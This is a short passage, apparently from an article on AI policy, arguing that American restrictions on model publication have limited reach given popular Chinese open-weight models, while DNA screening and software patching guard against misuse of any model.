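American rules also have limited reach. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall cites. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. His objection applies strongly to limits on what American companies may publish, but much less to DNA screening and software patching, which work against misuse of Chinese and American models alike.
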